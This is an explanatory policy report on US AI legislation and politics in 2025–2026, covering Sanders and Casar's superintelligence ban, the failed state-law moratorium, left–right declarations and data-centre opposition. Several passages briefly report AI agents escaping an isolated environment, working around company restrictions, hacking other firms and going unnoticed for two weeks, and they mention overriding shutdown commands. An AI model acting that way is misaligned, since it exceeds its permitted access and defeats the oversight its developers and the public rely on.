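The arguments about power and about loss of control call for different laws. Changing who owns AI would address the concern about power, but a publicly owned superintelligence could escape human control just as easily as a private one.

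### A half share for the public

The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Sanders introduced in June 2026, addresses the argument about power. It would create a pool of investments that the government holds on behalf of citizens. The money would come from a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

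Sanders told Drummond more bluntly that the public should own half of these industries, appoint half of their boards and receive half of the new wealth that AI creates. He argues that the public has already contributed its share, because companies trained AI on books, poems, journalism and scientific work, mostly without paying for them.

Sanders considers the board seats more important than the money. He said the public's directors could refuse a company's plan if it would cause mass unemployment, harm children or invade privacy. That is roughly right, but half of the directors on an evenly split board can block a proposal without being able to pass one of their own. They could therefore stop a new product more easily than they could order the company to abandon research already under way. Much of what an AI laboratory does also never reaches its board.

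OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spent about an hour with Sanders discussing the proposal and was, in the senator's words, "not enthusiastic".

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a separate bill based on the argument about probability. They introduced it on 23 September. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

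The summer's AI accidents had given Sanders and Casar an opening. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had hacked other companies. In OpenAI's case, more than a thousand AI agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

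The press release describes all of this as AI "escaping human control", which fits some cases better than others. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Meta's model reached the internet because of a misconfigured test. OpenAI's agents did break out of an isolated environment, but Walker explains that they were looking for the answers to an assignment, which is far less serious than overthrowing a government. Still, the company overlooked a thousand misbehaving agents for two weeks, so it was hardly supervising them.

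Sanders's office also presented the bill as holding AI companies to their own promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each pledged to stop or delay development if a system became too dangerous for their safeguards. The bill requires more than they promised, because it would stop them without waiting for them to find such a danger, and let them continue once they had satisfied a regulator.

The pause would begin at once. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would cover "advanced AI", meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and federal approval before deploying a system.

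The department would be a cabinet-level agency with expert advisers. It would monitor the most capable systems at every stage, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities, such as overriding a shutdown command, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. A person who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. A company would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves the company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Sanders's office compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

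Casar emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human input. He told reporters on a press call covered by Common Dreams that the bill targets this process. In the sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he says the bill would immediately halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The summary Stan describes is milder, and lists a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign for the department to watch.

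The difference matters because the companies have already begun to automate AI development. Krueger told the April panel that AI was writing almost all of the leading companies' code and that the companies were trying to automate the research too. A rule against AI that develops AI "instead of humans" would have to specify how much of the work a human must still do.

Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that the dangers are serious but objects to giving Washington this much power. It cites the losses of the Postal Service and Amtrak, though it admits that they don't prove an AI regulator would fail. Its better argument is that an agency that decides which AI systems may exist could be politicised, because any party would be tempted to control it.

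That should bother Sanders's supporters as well, because the head of a cabinet department normally answers to the president, and Sanders has called Trump the worst president in the country's history. The condition that ends the pause has a similar weakness. A president who wanted to punish the industry could prolong the pause by keeping the department short of staff, and one who wanted to help it could fill the posts with people who approve everything.

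### What the definition would catch

The definition of superintelligence changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from the announcement, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release of 23 September covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains, and it leaves out those that could be easily modified to do so.

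Those edits matter because a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks is close to what the industry calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and Walker reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the first version of the ban arguably covered a product that had just gone on sale.

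Whether the later version covers it depends on which humans the law uses as the benchmark. Today's best models probably outdo an average adult at most tasks done on a computer, from translation to tax law. They don't yet outdo the leading specialist in most fields, and nobody has built one that outdoes all of humanity working together. The press release doesn't specify which comparison applies, and a court could read "human" in any of these ways. "Most domains" is also ambiguous, because the answer changes depending on whether chemistry counts as one domain or thirty.

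The ban would clearly not cover a chess program that beats every grandmaster, since it is superhuman at only one thing. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* makes this point about specialised systems in general, and adds that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities had gone too far.

The ban also covers any AI, even a narrow one, with sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A model that was poor at law and poetry but could design a pandemic virus and get it made would be illegal, even if it had no tendency to use that ability. This criterion is sensible if the aim is to prevent catastrophe, but no regulator can test for it directly. The department would have to test for parts of the ability, such as hacking or virus design, and estimate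 the overall capability from the results.

In a social-media post on 3 September, Sanders defined superintelligence much more narrowly than the bill does, as a mind "smarter than any human" and able to operate independently, beyond human control. The bill would also cover a highly intelligent system that remained under human control.

A company could also commit a crime under the bill before anyone knew it had. The bill prohibits developing a superintelligence as well as deploying one, and developers often discover what a system can do only after training it. Tegmark told the April panel that researchers no longer program intelligence into these systems but "grow" them from data and computing power, without fundamentally understanding the result.

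This is why the 10^25 threshold would probably determine, in most cases, whether the pause applies. A company can count operations before it starts training. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the threshold in less than twelve days if they ran at full efficiency. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, above it. The pause would therefore cover far more than the few systems anyone might call superintelligent, and the charter rule would probably apply to chatbots people already use every day.

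The threshold could also let dangerous systems through. It is based on the number of operations used in training, and engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number. A fixed threshold would gradually become a less accurate measure of danger, so the department would have to keep adjusting it.

Sanders goes further than the scientists he quotes by making his ban on superintelligence permanent. The call for a prohibition that his office copied into the data-centre bill would allow superintelligence once it had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that it was safe. Congress could repeal Sanders's ban, but a company that solved the control problem would have no procedure for getting permission.

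### Owning the industry and halting it

If both of Sanders's bills passed, the public would own half of the AI industry, and the industry's most ambitious work would be banned. TechRadar notes that AI companies' valuations depend on the expectation of continued breakthroughs. If a company were worth $1 trillion and the ban cut its value by 40 per cent, the public's half share would fall from $500 billion to $300 billion.

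The incentives the fund would create are more worrying than the loss itself, since nobody would choose a bigger dividend over survival. Voters who received a yearly payment from AI profits would have a reason to resent every restriction that reduced it, and so would a Congress that had promised them the money. The fund could lead the public, like other shareholders, to press the regulator to move faster.

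The bills make more sense together if the fund is seen as insurance. Sanders's worst forecasts about jobs, in which machines do nearly all work better than people, depend on AI at or near the level his ban would forbid. If the ban held, fewer workers would lose their jobs and the country would need the fund less. If it failed, or if AI well short of superintelligence could replace most workers, half of the profits would be worth having. On this reading, the fund shares out the benefits of the AI that the ban permits.

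The public directors on a company's board could also help a little, because they might vote to report a dangerous result that the other owners would rather keep quiet. But they would need to know about the result and care more about safety than about the dividend.

### China and the pause

The most common objection to a ban is that China would keep developing the technology and win. Sanders told the Associated Press in response that Ronald Reagan had been smart enough to sit down with Mikhail Gorbachev and work out a nuclear treaty. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls to keep others from building it. Talks with China were plausible, because AI safety was expected to be central when Trump met Xi Jinping at the White House that same week.

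But Reagan and Gorbachev gave up weapons together, while the American ban would take effect whether or not China agreed to anything. Stopping alone would be a huge concession if the makers of a superintelligence could control it. If they couldn't, the United States would gain nothing by building it first. Even then, Sanders would need China to stop too, because a system that escaped control there would be as dangerous to Americans as one that escaped in the United States.

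The pause is harder to defend in this way than the ban. It would also hold back controllable AI that is useful to armies, hospitals and manufacturers. Chinese companies could catch up or pull ahead in those uses while Washington staffed a new department. Export controls might limit their gains, but they are awkward to impose on China when the United States needs it to sign an agreement.

Xue told the April panel that the picture of a race between the United States and China was inaccurate, and that both countries had an interest in common safety standards because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". Xue conceded that rivalry between the major powers was one reason international efforts had so far been fragmented and not very effective.

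### Who signed on

Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrain. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who does safety research at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. The bill could put both employers out of business, so endorsements like these weaken the theory that warnings of extinction are advertising, but they don't show how many employees at either company agree.

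The bill had less support among politicians. Casar's backing mattered because of his position in the Progressive Caucus, and Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that progressives in Congress saw the bill as a top priority. Casar was thinking about party strategy as well as safety policy. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, quote an interview from earlier in the year in which he said that Democrats were "in the wilderness" on AI and should become "AI populists".

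Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who sponsored the data-centre moratorium with Sanders, did not launch the superintelligence bill with him, though this does not show that she opposes it. Khanna had already rejected a pause on data centres, a much milder measure. In the same weeks, two Democratic governors who may run for president in 2028 chose regulation over prohibition. Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

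The bill had almost no chance of passing the Republican Congress of September 2026. The day before Sanders introduced it, Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in". He had just announced that "super intelligence" would replace "artificial intelligence" in official documents because it sounded better, and he apparently did not know that the word had a technical meaning.

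Sanders seems to have written the bill partly for the elections that followed. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he told Wu. By early December he was calling AI a national emergency, in a speech that again covered jobs and health as well as humanity's survival. He planned to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January. The Democrats will be stronger in the House, but Trump will still be able to veto it.

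## The populist right and its alliance with the left: the 99–1 Senate vote and the joint declarations

Any AI law that Trump dislikes will need Republican votes to survive a veto, and some of his longest-standing supporters are as alarmed about AI as Sanders is. In July 2025, right-wing populists and the left together stopped Congress from freezing state AI laws. They have since signed two joint declarations but have found it harder to write laws together.

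### How the ban got into the budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State AI Laws* (2025). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested the idea at a hearing in May 2025. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Cruz that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules, according to Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025).

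That month the House passed a ten-year ban as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. Hardly anyone outside Congress had noticed the ban, and some of the members who voted on the bill hadn't either. The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation* reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, was surprised to discover the ban after voting for the bill and said she would have voted no had she known about it.

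The Senate's rules forced Cruz to rewrite the provision. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but only if each provision directly affects the budget. A plain ban on state laws didn't meet that requirement. The Texas Tribune (2025) explains that Cruz therefore made federal funding conditional on states not regulating AI.

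Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. The condition applied only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, maintained that it held $42 billion of broadband grants hostage, and she repeats the charge in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Divided equally among 50 states, the $500 million fund comes to $10 million each, which many states would have given up to keep their laws. The $42 billion comes to $840 million each, which few could have turned down.

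### Who fought it

State officials had the most to lose. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that her legislature had just passed a law protecting children from AI and would not meet again for two years. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, wrote to Congress with 16 other Republican governors. They praised the budget bill and Trump's plans for "American AI dominance", but refused to give up the power to protect their citizens. Forty state attorneys general also objected, as did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the progressive Center for American Progress.

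In the Senate, Josh Hawley was among the first Republicans to demand that the provision be removed. Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also broke with their party over it. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the ban, four Republican defectors would be enough.

On the left, Cantwell and Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote an amendment to delete the provision. Sanders also opposed the ban, but Cantwell and Markey did the legislative work. Unions opposed it too, and the Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, called it "a disaster for communities and working people", according to The Dallas Express. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also wrote to senators. One of them, Megan Garcia, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

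Bannon contributed his audience by hosting the conservative activist Mike Davis on his podcast, *War Room*, where Davis urged viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for big technology companies. Davis also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) points out that Trump never said anything specific about the ban in public, although his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and his AI adviser, David Sacks, both supported it.

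### Why Cruz voted against his own provision

On the last weekend of June, Cruz made a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the ban. The ban would now last five years instead of ten, and would exempt laws protecting children and Nashville musicians, whose voices AI can imitate. Cruz said Trump had called this "a terrific agreement".

The exemptions covered a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, 130 organisations warned in a letter that this wording could still block the child-safety laws Blackburn wanted to save. Cruz would not remove the wording, and on Monday night Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell's effort to delete the whole provision.

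Bannon and his allies had also been angrily contacting Blackburn's office, and Davis gave *War Room* much of the credit for her reversal. Both the letter and the calls probably mattered, but only the letter identified a flaw in the text, and Blackburn said publicly that the language was the problem.

The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban shortly after four in the morning on 1 July. Cruz voted with the majority. Mark Beall, a lobbyist for AI safeguards, told Woolf that everyone had realised the votes to keep it weren't there. By then, voting to keep it would have been futile. Cruz blamed China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", but not the 17 Republican governors. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the one senator who voted to keep the ban, may not have been defending it. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says he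 was voting against every amendment on principle.

The 99–1 vote therefore exaggerates how much the Senate disliked preemption, since many of the 99 would probably have accepted the five-year compromise. Cruz claimed that this version would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support, and even the children's advocate Jim Steyer, who opposed the ban, thought it had looked likely to survive a few hours earlier. The vote also wasn't about superintelligence. The LessWrong essay, written from the AI safety side, concludes that the winning opposition had "essentially nothing" to do with its author's main worries.

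Blackburn's change of mind frustrated leaders of both commerce committees, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The IAPP thought it had also made her own bills on children's online safety and digital copies of performers much less likely to advance.

### Preemption by other means

Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. An attempt to attach it to the annual defence bill failed.

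Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to abolish state laws. But the government can make them expensive to defend. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against the original act.

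Supporters of preemption in Congress have been asking for less and less. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but let them regulate its use. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to give outside auditors full access to their records every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions, consumer groups and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

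The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would block new state requirements in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law stricter than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed. A floor offers little to a company that wants one national rulebook, because California could still impose stricter rules.

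Some Republican opponents of preemption would accept part of it. Doug Fiefia, a state legislator in Utah, told a Washington panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI", but he would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia wants states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

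### What moves the populist right

Right-wing populists have several reasons to fight the AI industry, and the reason affects which laws they will support.

Paxton's concern is children. She spent more than 20 years as a teacher and school counsellor, and doesn't want companies to "beta-test on our kids". She also wants Texas to stay lightly regulated so that AI firms can innovate there. These positions are consistent, since rules for chatbots that talk to teenagers need not slow research. But a politician who is angry about chatbots won't necessarily vote for a pause.

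Religious objections can go further, rejecting even a perfectly safe superintelligence as an idol. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, traces religious objections to the belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who covered transhumanism (the project of using technology to transcend human limits) for *War Room*, calls the attempt to build something greater than the human mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors". Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that many devout Christians regard AI as a "false god". However, a group of ministers who urged caution on the White House in May 2025 said they did not want the AI revolution to slow down.

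States' rights was the 2025 alliance's most respectable conservative argument. Greene wrote that states must keep the right to make laws "on AI and anything else". Blackburn and Bannon hold the principle less firmly. Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 would override state laws that conflict with it, as Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* notes, and Bannon wants the most powerful models to require Washington's approval. Both seem willing to let the federal government take power from the states if it offers protection in return.

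For more than a year, Bannon has warned Trump's supporters about jobs lost to AI. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies has gone further and recommended an alliance with organised labour. *Excerpts on AI*, a collection of quotations on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes his speech to the National Conservatism Conference, in which he said that unions have "a long history of confronting technological change" and that conservatives should learn from it.

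Many conservatives were angry at technology firms before they allied with the left over AI. They believe that social-media companies censored them during the pandemic and around elections, and they do not trust the same industry with something more powerful. They also resent its use of skilled foreign workers. Allen combined the two complaints in Dallas in September 2026, when he called AI systems "algorithmic immigrants" who had already broken into other companies. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, Donald Kendal of the free-market Heartland Institute writes that Sanders's fears about AI match his own almost exactly. But Kendal is reluctant to call for new regulation, so his agreement with Sanders may not lead to much legislation.

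Bannon also fears the technology itself. He told the same conservative conference that AI could have tremendous benefits but that its downside was "a bottomless pit". Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) includes him among the right-wingers who worry about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI's self-improvement, which Casar wants to outlaw, would run out of control.

### The Republican case for speed

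Republicans who want AI built fast have a good answer to the states' rights argument. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for the whole country. Greene's principle protects Texas from Congress, but it doesn't stop California's rules from affecting Texans, who can't vote out California's legislators. Ryan Fournier, who chairs Students for Trump and works for an AI startup, supported the moratorium because he thought it would stop Democratic states such as California and New York from "handing our future to Communist China".

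State AI laws do form a "patchwork", but its critics tend to exaggerate its size. Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *AI moratorium removed from 'Big, Beautiful Bill' in 99-1 Senate vote*, complained of more than 1,000 AI-related laws "popping up". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the industry's own count for 2025 as 1,134 bills introduced and 131 enacted, or about one in nine. Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, says many other industries already cope with rules that vary from place to place.

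These Republicans also cite economic growth and competition with China. Sacks warned in November 2025 that a reversal of AI investment could cause a recession (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Lutnick argued that the military and critical industries need American AI without interference from state politicians. The 2025 ban would have covered both rules that delay the most capable models and rules on deepfakes or chatbots for children, but his argument is weaker against the second group, which has little to do with military power.

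The investor Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence-software company Palantir, made a patriotic case for AI when he debated Allen in Dallas. He placed AI in the American tradition of railways and the Boeing 747, and suggested that Chinese propaganda was behind the complaints. Allen replied that this claim relied partly on a report about 200 accounts that few people had seen. Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, thought Allen had dominated. That is some evidence of the mood of a hard-right audience, but it does not show that Lonsdale was wrong about growth.

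### Humans First and the White House

The populist right has tried to persuade Trump that his own base wants regulation. In May 2026 Humans First, which calls itself a grassroots conservative organisation, published a letter from more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon. They asked for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous AI models before release, and compared such systems to nuclear technology and aircraft. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring approval. The same week, Trump pulled out of signing an executive order on AI that many in Washington had considered certain.

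The group's chair, Amy Kremer, is a longtime Tea Party figure, and its spokesman, Chris Barron, campaigned for Trump in 2016. But a source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in Humans First had "any access, visibility, or influence" at the White House. Some conservative outlets have disavowed the organisation, and critics call it a left-wing-backed astroturf campaign, meaning one that only pretends to come from ordinary people.

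Critics point to liberals who carried anti-Trump signs at the group's protests against data centres. Barron answers that Trump's movement grew by winning converts. The signs are weak evidence, since anyone can turn up at a protest. But the White House's coldness does show that the letter's signatories can't win the president's support, however many of his voters agree with them.

### Two texts, one organiser

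The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, organised both declarations signed by people from the left and the populist right.

The first, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, calls in one sentence for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. Sanders's office later copied that sentence into his data-centre bill. The institute's website shows about 134,000 signatures (Future of Life Institute). The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and five Nobel laureates.

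The sentence doesn't specify a regulator, a penalty or who would judge when scientists have reached a consensus, and it doesn't mention other countries. Bannon, who wants to cut China off, can therefore sign it alongside a Sanders supporter who hopes for a treaty.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is more ambitious, with 33 principles. It repeats the prohibition and also calls for off-switches, tests of chatbots before release, labels on AI-generated material, and criminal penalties for some executives. It rejects bailouts for AI companies and legal personhood for AI. It was drafted in workshops and ratified in New Orleans in January. Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* describes an earlier gathering there of about 90 people, who did not know who else was coming until they walked in.

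*"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Toscano's institute among the organisations behind the declaration. Bannon and Beck endorsed it alongside the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The list has since grown to 313 organisations and 908 people, including Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

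The Future of Life Institute also launched *Protect What's Human*, an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million that focuses on five states, including Iowa, Kentucky and North Carolina. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the institute has also funded 30 media projects on AI safety. Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. But Bannon, Hawley and the governors fought the moratorium before either declaration existed, so the institute is unlikely to have created their opposition. It has given them a place to meet people from the left and a declaration to sign with them.

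That text leaves out most of what the signatories would argue about. It does not mention unions, China, data centres, racial discrimination or public ownership, or specify whether states or Washington should write the rules. One principle is that people should share broadly in the prosperity AI creates. Sanders could cite it to support his proposal for a half share in the companies, and a conservative to support a tax cut.

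Labour clearly wanted more than the declaration offered. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American union federation, supported the declaration but published a supplement the same day. In it, the institute asks for stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection, civil rights at work and a say for workers in AI research, and warns against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. Attack of the Fanboy's *Some of America's biggest ideological enemies just signed the same AI declaration* quotes Allen, via NBC News, as calling the declaration "the product of painstaking consensus" among people ranging from "reasonable techno-optimists" to "quasi-Luddites".

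### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On 15 September 2026 the institute brought Sanders and Bannon to Washington for its Pro-Human Assembly. Bannon spoke directly after Sanders and praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk", as Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) report in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*. Both attacked the billionaires who run the industry.

Sanders and Bannon differed on almost everything the government should do next. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party that day, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). Sanders wanted Congress to act, but Bannon thought legislation would take too long and preferred an executive order. Trump, who would have to sign the order, had called the fear of AI destroying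 humanity "a hoax" the day before.

Bannon does not want to halt American AI. In NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), he said that cutting China off would give Washington time to build a regulator, perhaps one like the old Atomic Energy Commission. He would also expel Chinese nationals who work for American AI companies. Expelling them could slow American AI more than he intends. Of 100 top Chinese researchers who worked at American companies or universities in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions years later, and at least some of those expelled would presumably take their skills to China.

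Bannon also distrusts the AI companies that now ask for regulation. He thinks new rules could give the largest companies a "moat" against competitors while the public bears the financial risk. They would then be what Yandle calls "bootleggers", businesses that support regulation because they profit from it. This distrust could lead Bannon to oppose a bill that the AI safety movement supports.

### Where they agree

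| Issue | The left | The populist right | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Sanders, Warren and Markey oppose it | Bannon, Hawley and Greene oppose it | They have kept it out of federal law |
| Superintelligence | Sanders and Casar want a ban and a pause on advanced AI | Bannon signed the call for a prohibition but rejects a halt to American AI | Two declarations; no joint bill |
| Child safety | Tests and legal liability for chatbots | Much the same, often with arguments from faith and family | Bills with sponsors from both parties |
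| Public ownership | Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest companies | Bannon attacks bailouts; Kendal distrusts government control | Opposition to bailouts |
| Unions | More collective bargaining and a say over AI at work | Toscano wants conservatives to learn from unions | Joint campaigns; nothing on bargaining rights |
| China | A treaty and scientific cooperation | No chips, technology or jobs for China | Export controls, for different purposes |
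| Surveillance | Casar wants tighter limits on data brokers | Libertarians and some state Republicans want limits too | State bills; plans for Congress |

Preemption is the only issue on which the left and the populist right want the same result without reservation, and there they just have to vote no, which a blocking coalition does well. The agreement on surveillance is older than AI, and Casar's partners on it are mostly libertarians, who distrust the government more than they distrust corporations.

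The best evidence of a deeper alliance is the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill by Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable when their systems hack someone, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Murphy says that the AI industry controls Trump's White House, and Hawley is the closest the Senate has to a right-wing populist on technology. Liability suits such a partnership because courts would enforce it, so the sponsors don't have to agree on a new agency, trust the president who appoints its head, or settle what to do about China.

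Efforts to protect people from particular abuses have also succeeded. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act against non-consensual deepfakes, with wide support from both parties and an endorsement from Melania Trump. Hardly anyone wanted to argue the other side, so it was an easy test of the alliance.

Rules for the most powerful models are a harder issue for the alliance. Humans First wants the government to approve dangerous models before release, and Sanders's bill would require federal approval before a company deploys one. They are closer to each other on this than either is to Trump, but they have no joint bill. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in the idea of a superintelligence ban, but the only sponsors it names for the ban are Sanders, Casar and Ro Khanna. Sanders attached his approval rule to a pause that Bannon rejects, and Bannon wants to let Trump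 act first.

Most of the cross-party work on such models comes from nearer the centre. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has two Democratic chairs, one Republican chair and more than two dozen members (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). House leaders of both parties support tighter limits on chip exports to China, which is closer to Bannon's policy than to a treaty.

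Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and from January will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Greene, who would have been an obvious candidate to join them, has given up her House seat.

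## Data centres: residents, environmentalists and unions

The Pro-Human declaration leaves out data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. Yet ordinary Americans have had more chance to vote on data centres than on any other part of the AI industry. A company that wants to build one usually needs land, water, a great deal of electricity and the approval of local officials. Residents can go to their city council's meetings even if they have never followed a bill through Congress.

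Bart and Amy Snyder, who farm in Wolcott, Indiana, didn't know what a data centre was until they learned that officials had approved one 300 yards from their home. According to Mickle's *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*, they feared it would drain the local aquifers, so they sued to stop it and started a campaign to unseat three county officials. The Snyders call themselves "hard-core Republicans" and support Trump, but Bart no longer cares which party his allies belong to and says "we'll join forces" with anyone who is against data centres.

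### Piqua, Ohio

In November 2025 the city commission of Piqua, a town of about 20,000 people in western Ohio, approved a data centre on a 600-acre site without telling residents which company was behind it. According to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026), the commissioners held an emergency vote, which let them skip the usual three readings. The city had signed a non-disclosure agreement with the developer, J5 LLC, and could not say who owned the company.

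More than 2,500 people signed an online petition against the data centre project in Piqua, Ohio, citing water, noise and the cost of energy. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* traced J5 to Meta through one line in a Nevada corporate filing, which gave a building at Meta's headquarters as J5's address. Hunterbrook says large technology companies use front companies to protect their reputations and avoid tipping off competitors. WHIO-TV reported that Piqua did not publicly name Meta until August 2026, when the city announced that Meta would give it $8 million for emergency services.

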